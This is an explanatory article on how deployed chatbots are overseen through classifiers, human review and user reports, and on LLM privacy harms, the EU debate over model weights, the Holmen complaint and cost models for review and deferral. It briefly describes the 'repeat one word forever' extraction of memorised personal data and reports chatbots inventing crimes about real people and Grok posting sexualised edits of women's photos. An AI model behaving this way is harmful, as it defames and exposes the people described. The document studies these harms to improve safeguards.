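# Human Review and User Reporting as Safeguards for Deployed Language Models

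## How people oversee a language model that is already in use

A language model is a program that generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their models to the public as chatbots. Software does nearly all the checking of what users send and what the models write, because there is too much text for people to check it all. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's automated checks have to process trillions of tokens.

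Human review is a form of human oversight in which a person reads a model's output or a conversation and can change what happens next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. Under this definition, oversight is effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe. That condition is demanding, and *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), warns that simply adding a human is unlikely to prevent a system from harming people.

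### The path of one message

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether his landlord has a criminal record, and the chatbot wrongly says she was convicted of fraud.

Before the model answers, one or more classifiers check the question. A classifier is an automated system that scores a message or output for a given risk and flags it if the score exceeds a set threshold. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. They check everything that enters the conversation, including files, stored memory and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They look for a few dangers, chiefly offensive hacking, risky biology and some kinds of AI development. A flagged request usually goes to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. OpenAI typically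 warns the user or blocks the answer, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

More checks run while the model is generating its reply. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialised chip, summarises what the large companies have disclosed. Anthropic's output classifier scores the reply token by token and stops it when the score crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind uses probes, small detectors that monitor the model's internal activity rather than its text, to catch misuse of Gemini for hacking. OpenAI described a two-stage check on its GPT-5 thinking models, in which a fast classifier picks out messages about biological risks and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the response. Anthropic can also steer an answer without blocking it by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives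 along with the user's message.

The tenant's question resembles none of these dangers and would probably pass. The answer appears on his screen, and a copy goes into a log. Any later review depends on such a copy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to accept that it would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

Meanwhile, people have begun to act on the answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example from an imaginary insurer. A claims officer asks an assistant whether a policy covers water damage, reads the reply and writes "not covered" on the file, so that somebody's claim now depends on generated text.

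### Where a person can step in

The insurer could have a second person check the reply before it goes into the file. This is pre-release review, which must finish before anyone receives the output or acts on it. The EDPS considers this the most consequential moment for oversight because the harm has not yet happened. Pre-release review is impractical for a public chatbot that streams its answers within seconds. It makes more sense when an output can wait an hour and is sensitive, meaning that it could seriously harm someone if it is wrong, disclosed or acted on.

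During a conversation, the user is usually the only person present. Chatbot providers tell users to check important information, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) ask users to approve certain steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. Relying on users also does nothing for the person the information is about, such as a user's landlord, who may never have opened the chatbot.

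Company staff usually get involved only after a conversation has been flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of behaviour. They can dismiss the case, act on a violation, or pass the case to someone with more authority or expertise. In OpenAI's work against child sexual abuse material, human experts look at a case only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. Those experts therefore do not see cases that the classifier misses.

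Outside reports can alert a company to cases that no classifier flagged. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports and external notices alongside automated detection. In it, the company also promises to tell the person reporting, "as appropriate", whether it took action. If the tenant shows the landlord his screen, she can report what she sees.

Finally, staff can read a sample of past conversations on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. *MATRI* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a maternal health assistant in live use. Reviewers removed duplicates and small talk, then looked for missed emergencies, needless escalations, calculation errors and lost context. They used the reviews to find recurring faults, not to compute an overall safety rate. Anthropic has a variant for harm that only shows across many exchanges. Software summarises each interaction, then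 summarises the summaries, and Anthropic staff review the accounts that look worrying.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight sort these positions by where the human stands relative to a "loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the expression to aviation, where an operator had to prevent accidents, to autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise force, and to machine learning, where people labelled data. Usage is correspondingly loose. Singapore's data protection commission, the PDPC, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, while Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish them. A British military ethics guide, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, shows that whether a human is in the loop depends on which loop one means. A pilot who decides to launch a missile is in the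 loop for the launch but not for the guidance, because the missile guides itself to the target.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a clearer test by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if no output can then take effect, and a switch if the output goes ahead anyway but they can redirect the process. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even when the reviewer approves everything.

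On this approach each position comes down to what the person can still change:

- A person **in the loop** can withhold the output, because it goes nowhere without their approval.
- A person **on the loop** can stop or alter an output that would otherwise go ahead, provided they act in time.
- A person **over the loop** is too late, or too far removed, to change the individual output. They can change what comes after it: the rules, the thresholds, the model, the user's access.

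Baum and Laux would not use the last label. They count after-the-fact review as a delayed form of being on the loop, and setting rules in advance as an anticipatory form. But they draw the same line, based on whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes.

Most of the human review that chatbot companies describe happens after the user has seen the model's answer. An OpenAI reviewer who opens a flagged conversation can ban the user, which may prevent serious harm, but cannot take back an answer the user has already read. Darapaneni and colleagues expect that people in the loop, who approve each decision, will rubber-stamp more as volume rises, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People on the loop lose vigilance, and people over it notice individual harm late. They advise combining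 these positions according to the stakes and reserving individual approval for the gravest decisions.

### Neighbouring work that is not safety review

Companies also pay raters to compare or label model answers so that engineers can train the next version. These judgments shape how the model behaves in future, but raters aren't expected to help the person in the conversation they are reading. Baum and Laux complain that computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" for both this labelling and the power to override a live decision. One employee may do both jobs, but only the power to override makes them an overseer.

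Customer support deals with users' problems with the product, such as a lost password or a wrong charge, but its work can overlap with oversight. OpenAI, for example, accepts appeals against enforcement through both its support service and a dedicated address. A support agent who receives a claim of harm has to recognise it and pass it on.

Anthropic says that before it launches a new model, its testers give the model prompts about child exploitation or self-harm. Other models grade the replies, and people check the grading. These conversations harm no one because the prompts come from testers. The results can lead the company to delay a launch or add safeguards, but they cannot show what the model will tell a particular tenant about their landlord.

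Messages from the public need similar sorting. A report is a claim that an output has caused or may cause harm, and its sender expects a response. A user who clicks thumbs-down is expressing dissatisfaction and doesn't expect a reply. Tools like the "Send feedback" button on Claude fall in between. Anthropic uses the button to collect complaints about wrongly blocked requests, which help it tune its classifiers, but it doesn't answer them individually.

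A legal complaint invokes a right. Darapaneni and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, and the EU's data protection law, which lets them contest certain automated decisions. A company sends an incident notice to a regulator, and the injured person may not know about it. The false fraud conviction could produce any of these messages. A reporting channel is the whole route by which someone makes a complaint and the company assesses it, answers it and, where justified, repairs the harm. It has to sort these messages by type when they arrive.

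### Four rates, and a table of 1,000 messages

How much work reaches reviewers, and how much of it is worth their time, depends on simple arithmetic. Take 1,000 messages, of which 20 are harmful, and an invented classifier:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The catch rate, which engineers call recall, is the share of harmful messages that the classifier identifies, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. So even with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the classifier sends reviewers nearly three harmless messages for every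 harmful one.

With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate,

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The low base rate is the main cause of the low precision. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, Cyber Daily reported. In 100,000 messages at that rate, the invented classifier would catch 45 of the 50 that contain such indicators and raise almost 5,000 false alarms, so less than 1% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right at the same catch rate, it would have to raise only one false alarm in about 2,200 harmless messages. The base rate is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* cautions that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can shift the reported numbers considerably.

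A classifier's test score is a poor guide to how many false alarms reviewers will see. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, discusses earlier measurements on real user traffic in which precision, the share of flags that were correct, ranged from 11.4% for one system to 77.7% for another. A few percent of that traffic was harmful, compared with 43.7% of one of the paper's own test sets and 100% of another. A detector that flags freely scores well on such test sets. The definition of harm also matters. Some systems in the comparison have a category for privacy and the Polish scheme does not, so a flag can be correct under one policy and a false alarm under another.

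Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A better classifier can reduce this tradeoff. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The company checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful content, but did not report what share it caught.

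*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, points out that the share of messages a system blocks does not alone show how many blocks were mistaken. Someone has to judge a sample independently to find out. The share of violations the system catches is even harder to measure because the missed ones are among the messages nobody flagged, which is a good reason to include unflagged conversations in a periodic audit.

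### What carried over from social media

Many of these oversight tools are older than chatbots. Social media companies already used user reports, appeals, account bans, queues of flagged posts and hash-matching, in which software compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) names similar tools, including blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery. In a report under the EU's law on online platforms, OpenAI lists remedies familiar from forum moderation, such as disabling the link to a shared conversation or removing a post.

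The comparison with platform moderation is loose when the company's own model wrote the text. A platform decides whether to host what somebody else wrote, while a chatbot company can stop a response midway, change the model's instructions or retrain it, and cannot attribute the text to another author. But fewer people are in a position to report a harmful answer. A defamatory post is public, so its victim or her friends may find it and report it, whereas the chatbot's answer appeared only on the tenant's screen. Removal also achieves less. Deleting a post removes that copy, but OpenAI could disable a shared link to the tenant's conversation and the model might still make the same accusation to the next person who asks about the landlord. If that happens after the company has told the landlord that the problem is fixed, it is a recurrence, and she may again be the last to hear of it.

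## Which outputs violate someone's privacy

The landlord has a privacy complaint even though the chatbot revealed no secret about her. A privacy violation is an output or disclosure that exposes, invents or infers personal information in a way that the person it describes can legitimately object to. European law calls this person the "data subject". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets data subjects ask a company what information it holds about them and demand that the company correct it or, in some cases, erase it. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so a false statement about someone can breach it.

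### Six kinds of violation

What a company can fix depends on where the fault is. It may be in the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine what the model writes. It may also be in a web page the chatbot found, a stored conversation, or a product setting that controls what the service lets people do.

| Kind | Who is harmed | Are they likely to know? | Where the fault lies |
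|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating memorised personal data | Anyone named in the training text | Rarely | Weights |
| Assembling data through web search | The person looked up | Rarely, until someone uses the data | Search results, and settings that allow the lookup |
| Inferring a private trait | The person who wrote the text, or whom it describes | Almost never | Weights, applied to text that a user supplies |
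| Inventing a damaging claim | The person named | Only if they ask, or someone shows them | Usually weights, sometimes a misread search result |
| Exposing a user's chat | The user and anyone the chat mentions | If the company or a finder tells them | Stored chat or sharing setting |
| Producing intimate images | The person depicted | Often, if someone posts the image | Mainly product settings |

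Memorisation became widely known in November 2023, when a team led by Milad Nasr told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever and it output training text, including a real person's contact details. That person had no way of noticing, so only the researchers could report it. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Staufer (2025) tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that models memorise more about people with a larger web presence, and that larger models memorise more. Being obscure protects people only partly, because earlier work that Staufer reviews found that word-for-word memorisation is more likely for rare sequences with little context.

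A chatbot with web access can do similar harm even if its weights contain nothing about the person. In December 2025 the news site Futurism reported that it had given Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 private individuals and got a correct current home address for ten of them. The operator can make its chatbot refuse such requests, but the addresses stay online until the sites hosting them take them down, so the person may have to complain to both the operator and the sites.

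Privacy violations are even harder to repair when a model infers personal information. Staufer cites a 2023 experiment by Robin Staab and colleagues in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender or income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. The trait may not be recorded anywhere before somebody asks, so there may be no entry to delete. A company can train or instruct its model to decline such guesses, but the person who wrote the posts will hardly ever learn about a guess and be able to complain.

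Victims have a better chance of finding out when the claims are invented. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes several cases from 2023. In one, widely publicised in April, ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. Binns himself discovered that a clickbait website he had never spoken to had quoted him on whether an AI could replace the actor who played Hagrid in the Harry Potter films. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model made up the quotation. They point out that libel law focuses more on damages than on preventing further false statements.

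The exposure of chats is closer to an ordinary data leak. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug was showing some users the titles of other people's conversations. Engineers could fix the bug without changing the model. In July 2025, users who shared a chat by link could tick a box to make it discoverable, and search engines then listed thousands of these chats. OpenAI withdrew the option. Both incidents could also harm people who had never used ChatGPT, since users discuss their spouses, patients and colleagues. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also pays contractors to read real chats, which is a deliberate practice, not a leak.

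Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit ordinary photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. Many of the women found out because the pictures appeared under their own posts, but someone whose classmate makes such an image in a private app may never find out. In January 2026, X said it would block Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes, a product change that requires no new model.

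### Contextual integrity

Knowing the kind of violation helps a company find the fault, but a reviewer first has to decide whether the output was a violation at all. Chatbots write about real people all the time, mostly without harm. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a test she called contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. A reviewer can apply it by identifying who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence or under a legal duty. A doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but sending the same diagnosis to the patient's employer breaks the norm. An output can therefore violate someone's privacy even if the information in it is already available elsewhere.

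In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identifies the figure as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. Contextual integrity gives him little to object to, because encyclopaedias print public figures' birth dates and people expect to be told them. His objection is that the date was false, so it has to rest on the GDPR's accuracy rule.

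A newspaper may report a conviction, but the case for repeating the story weakens as the years pass. Search engines in Europe already make such judgments, because a 2014 ruling by the EU's highest court lets people ask them to stop listing a page under their name. Staufer reports that Google receives about 47,000 such requests a month. It approves between 48.2% and 96.8% of them in sensitive categories such as crime and home address, against 3.4% to 34.4% in categories such as professional information and wrongdoing. The recipient's purpose matters too. A tenant about to pay a deposit has some claim to know about a landlord's recent fraud, but much less to know about shoplifting at nineteen. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, warns that users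 may extract from a language model what search engines no longer list.

Binns and Edwards mention Jeffrey Battle, an aerospace expert to whom a chatbot attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist with the same name. Each statement was true of one of the two men, and the terrorist's conviction is a legitimate subject of public discussion. The chatbot's error was confusing the two men. This is hard to fix because if the company blocks the name, it also suppresses accurate answers about both of them.

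A chatbot that gives out a landlord's correct home address may violate her privacy even if the address is already online, depending on who receives it. Her neighbours know where she lives, and her tenant may need the address to send a formal notice, but a violent former partner has no such claim. The words and the source would be identical in both cases, and the chatbot usually cannot tell who is asking. A company therefore has to choose a general rule, and a rule strict enough to stop the former partner will sometimes obstruct the tenant. Contextual integrity identifies the right question, which is who receives the information and on what terms, but it doesn't supply the answer because it relies on settled expectations, and there are few yet about what a chatbot may compile.

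### Do the weights contain personal data?

A person can base a privacy complaint on a model's output, but her rights apply to the model itself only if its weights count as personal data.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not contain personal data. Software first splits the name Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts numbers that express how these fragments relate to others, so that "ller" becomes more likely after "Mü" in some contexts. The model contains no entry for Mia Müller. The EU's highest court has treated vehicle identification numbers and internet addresses as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The HmbBfDI found no such pointer in the fragments or in the relations between them.

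The HmbBfDI notes that Denmark's authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report. A report that contains only aggregated findings is not personal data, even if the statisticians worked from personal data. *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), from the German industry association Bitkom, likewise argues that storage means keeping data so that someone can retrieve it in its original format, whereas weights encode statistical relationships.

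Extraction experiments like Nasr's are the obvious objection. The HmbBfDI answered that an output may match the training text by coincidence, and that checking requires the training data, which companies seldom publish in full. Under EU law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and takes proportionate effort. Extraction attacks might be illegal in Germany. One estimate put the cost of an attack at only $200, but the HmbBfDI replied that this covered only the queries, not the expertise, the time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

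The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, instead looks at what people can get out of a model, whatever form the information has inside. Under its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both assessments must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to examine the company's documentation case by case. *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, by Varytimidou, quotes the board's statement that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", which means that some may be.

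Pesch, a law professor, goes further and considers it highly likely or even certain that some people will be identified through public general-purpose models, since users can draw training data out of a chatbot with a prompt as simple as "Who is…". If she is right, much of the HmbBfDI's argument about effort fails. The argument from fragments is also weaker than it looks, because people can still recognise a face in a compressed photograph even though compression has permanently discarded part of the original.

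Staufer's study shows how one might check a model for a particular person without its training data. The method takes a true statement about the person and compares it with false alternatives, using the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower the more probable a sentence is under the model. For a person *h* and a possible fact *v*, the score is

*s*(*h*, *v*) = [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)] − *α* × average of [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*′, *v*)].

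Here *h*₀ is a neutral subject such as "This person", *h*′ runs over similar names, and *α* sets the size of the correction. The first bracket measures how much the person's name raises the probability of the fact. The second part subtracts the rise that similar names produce, so that the model doesn't score well merely by guessing that someone with a Norwegian name is Norwegian. Staufer counts a fact as learned if it ranks above the false alternatives. The method requires someone who knows the true answer, as the person concerned usually does.

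*Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that a model contains only the few personal facts that occurred often in its training data, and that retrieving them takes the right prompt. Whether anyone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application.

The HmbBfDI may since have abandoned its earlier position. Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that it did so at a court hearing in Cologne on 22 May 2025. Her account relies on two people who were present, one of them from the plaintiff's side, and the court's minutes do not record what the commissioner said. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has stated that models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. Two of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), also concluded in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that people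 can extract personal data from large models.

The dispute over weights matters less to a complainant in practice than it might seem. Even on the HmbBfDI's original view, she can demand access, correction and, where applicable, erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs from whoever is responsible for the service. The landlord can therefore object to the fraud accusation without showing that the weights are personal data. If the model is not anonymous, she can also argue that her rights extend to the weights, and that filtering out the accusation is therefore not enough. Pesch, who thinks the weights are personal data, accepts that a filter may sometimes be the fairer remedy, because removing one person's data from a model can make other people's data easier to extract.

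### The complaint of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had tried to kill a third son and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes were fictitious, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, according to the complaint noyb (2025) filed for him. The age gap between the invented victims was also close to a real gap between his sons. It is unclear how ChatGPT arrived at this mixture of true and false details, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*.

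Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb took the case to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's accuracy rule. Noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

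By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer, though the original conversation still existed. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false data may also remain inside the model, and that a company cannot escape the law by hiding an error from users or by warning them that the chatbot makes mistakes. According to noyb, OpenAI had said in the birth date case that it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

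The claim about what remains in the model is the weaker part of noyb's case. Nobody has shown that the murder story was in the training data, and the model may have made it up while answering. The claim about the output is stronger, though lawyers dispute even that. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. An answer that gives a full name, a real town, a date and a prison sentence plainly appears factual.

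noyb had tried to keep the case out of Ireland, whose Data Protection Commission it accuses of shielding companies through inaction. The complaint describes OpenAI's Dublin office as a sales outpost, with 22 employees visible on LinkedIn and no real power over the model. The attempt failed, and by 30 June 2025 the Irish commission had become the lead authority. On 24 November 2026, twenty months after the filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending and had logged no event since that June.

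## When a human check is worth having

Suppose an OpenAI employee had read ChatGPT's answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen before Holmen did. To keep the accusation from reaching him, the employee would have needed the power to withhold the answer, a way to find out whether it was true, enough time to check, and a reason to make the effort. Similarly, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define overseers as effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

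### How each condition can fail alone

Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Its members could not have corrected any grades, however much information, time or goodwill they had. Such arrangements can also be unfair to the overseers. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

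A conscientious reviewer with enough time and full authority to block a claim can still lack the information needed to check it. Suppose such a reviewer must check the claim that the tenant's landlord has a fraud conviction, but has no access to court records. The claim reads well and the offence is plausible, so the reviewer can only guess. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a forum of data protection authorities, holds that an overseer needs access to all the information relevant to the decision.

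In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants knew the subject and had a sample solution, but they had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades. People with plenty of time can still lose attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

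Finally, a reviewer may see the error and have the means and time to stop the output, but still let it through. This can happen if reviewers must write a report for every override but need do nothing extra to approve an output. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A manager who oversees a hiring system for fairness but is also responsible for the quality of the recruits has a similar problem, because correcting an unfair ranking may mean interviewing people who look weaker on paper.

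Employers can address most of these problems. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight, and planted errors that test whether operators are still paying attention. It also recommends that operators be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

A reviewer can stop a harmful output only if all four conditions hold. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, a reviewer could stop at most 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of harmful outputs.

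### The expected-loss rule

Even a good reviewer can cost more than they save. Let *p* be the chance that an output is harmful and *L* the loss if the company releases it. Releasing it unchecked then costs *pL* on average. With pre-release review, the reviewer catches a share *r* of the harmful outputs, which leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The company also pays *c* for each review, including the cost of delay. And the reviewer wrongly blocks a share *f* of the good outputs, losing a value *B* each time. Review is cheaper than unchecked release when

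*p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*prL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

With the invented figures *L* = $10,000, *r* = 0.6, *c* = $2, *f* = 0.05 and *B* = $4, the left side is $6,000 × *p* and the right side is about $2.20. Review then pays if more than about 1 output in 2,700 is harmful. If the catch rate *r* falls to 0.1 because the reviewer is tired or cannot look anything up, each review still costs $2, but review pays only if more than about 1 output in 455 is harmful.

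So far the alternative to review has been to release everything, but the company could also release nothing of this kind, which would lose $4 on each good output. With that option included, review at *r* = 0.6 is cheapest only in a narrow range of harm rates, from roughly 1 harmful output in 2,700 to 1 in 2,200. At higher rates, the checks, the wrongly blocked outputs and the harm that the reviewer misses together cost more than releasing nothing. Review is never the cheapest option at *r* = 0.1, or whenever a check costs as much as the output is worth. The EDPS checklist similarly advises that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks.

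*L* is the least certain number in the calculation. A figure of $10,000 may be about right for a wrongly refused insurance claim, but it means little when the harm is a death, or a violent former partner at the landlord's door. The company pays for the review while someone else bears most of the harm, and if that person never finds out, the company's own losses may be close to zero. *L* is also an average. Suppose one harmful output in 1,000 costs $5 million and the others cost $5,000 each. The average is about $10,000, but a reviewer who catches 60% of the ordinary cases and always misses the $5 million ones prevents only about half as much loss as the formula predicts.

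A company can avoid pricing the harm by calculating what it costs to stop one harmful output, which is (*c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*) / (*pr*). If 1 output in 100,000 is harmful, the company spends about $370,000 for each one the hypothetical reviewer stops, or $2.2 million if the catch rate is 0.1. Someone still has to decide whether that is too much to spend to prevent, say, a fatal dosing error, but the decision is then directly about the error.

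### Passing on the doubtful cases

A company can lower its costs by reviewing only some outputs. In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise declines, with a fixed penalty for each refusal. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the study of this tradeoff between errors and refusals to a 1970 paper by Chow.

Learning to defer also takes account of who will receive the case. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes the task as learning from labelled examples which expert should handle each input. An expert may be a human specialist or a more expensive model. Suppose the insurer's assistant has low confidence on two cases, one involving flood damage and the other an obscure marine clause. If the claims officer knows floods well but is no more likely than the assistant to interpret the marine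 clause correctly, only the flood case should go to her. In the two-stage version, engineers leave the model unchanged and train only the part that routes cases. One known difficulty is that a few experts may be the best choice for most inputs.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the queue. Their system asks a language model the same question several times and treats the number of matching answers as its confidence level. Let *h* be the share of answers at a given level that are correct, and *e* the cost of a wrong answer. The best policy is to defer when

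*e*(1 − *h*) > *M*,

where *M* is the cost of the expert's time plus the future cost of making the queue longer. If a wrong answer costs $100 and *M* is $5, the system should defer at any level where fewer than 95% of answers are correct. If a backlog pushes *M* up to $20, it should defer only below 80%. This is the expected-loss rule for a perfect reviewer, with *r* = 1 and *f* = 0, since Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right.

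At the start *h* is unknown, and the system can estimate it only from the cases it defers, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. If a few lucky early results make a poor confidence level look reliable, the system stops deferring at that level and gets no further data to correct the error. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that guards against this by assuming an accuracy near the bottom of the range that the evidence allows, so it keeps deferring until there is strong evidence that it can stop. They tested it with Qwen language models on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. In the medical test, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts cleared each case before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low once cases piled up.

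Neither method catches a confident error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them with high confidence. If 98% of the confident answers and 60% of the other 100 are correct, there are 18 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Deferring the 100 doubtful cases to a perfect expert removes the 40 errors but leaves the other 18, nearly a third of the total. The routing system may have an accurate estimate of the confident group's 98% accuracy, but it cannot identify the 18 wrong answers, so the expert would have to read all 900 to find every error. Asking the model again may not help either, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

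Sterz and colleagues mention a refinement in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen minimum probability, and a human decides whenever the set has more than one answer. People are more accurate on some tasks when they choose from such a set. But if the only answer in the set is wrong, it still bypasses the human.

The EDPS gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A system that has not detected a truck cannot alert the driver to any uncertainty about it. Reviewers can estimate how common such errors are by reading a random sample of confident answers. In the earlier example, reviewers who read 50 answers would find one error on average and miss the other 17.

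### Four kinds of output

The figures in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works. The last column compares review with releasing everything and with withholding everything.

| Output | *L* | *r* | *c* | *f* | *B* | Review is cheapest when harmful outputs number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reply to a patient | $100,000 | 0.6 | $10 | 0.05 | $40 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,400 |
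| A private person's home address | $10,000 | 0.1 | $2 | 0.05 | $4 | Never |
| Email from an agent | $2,000 | 0.7 | $0.25 | 0.02 | $5 | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 130 |
| Ordinary chat | $50 | 0.6 | $2 | 0.05 | $0.10 | Never |

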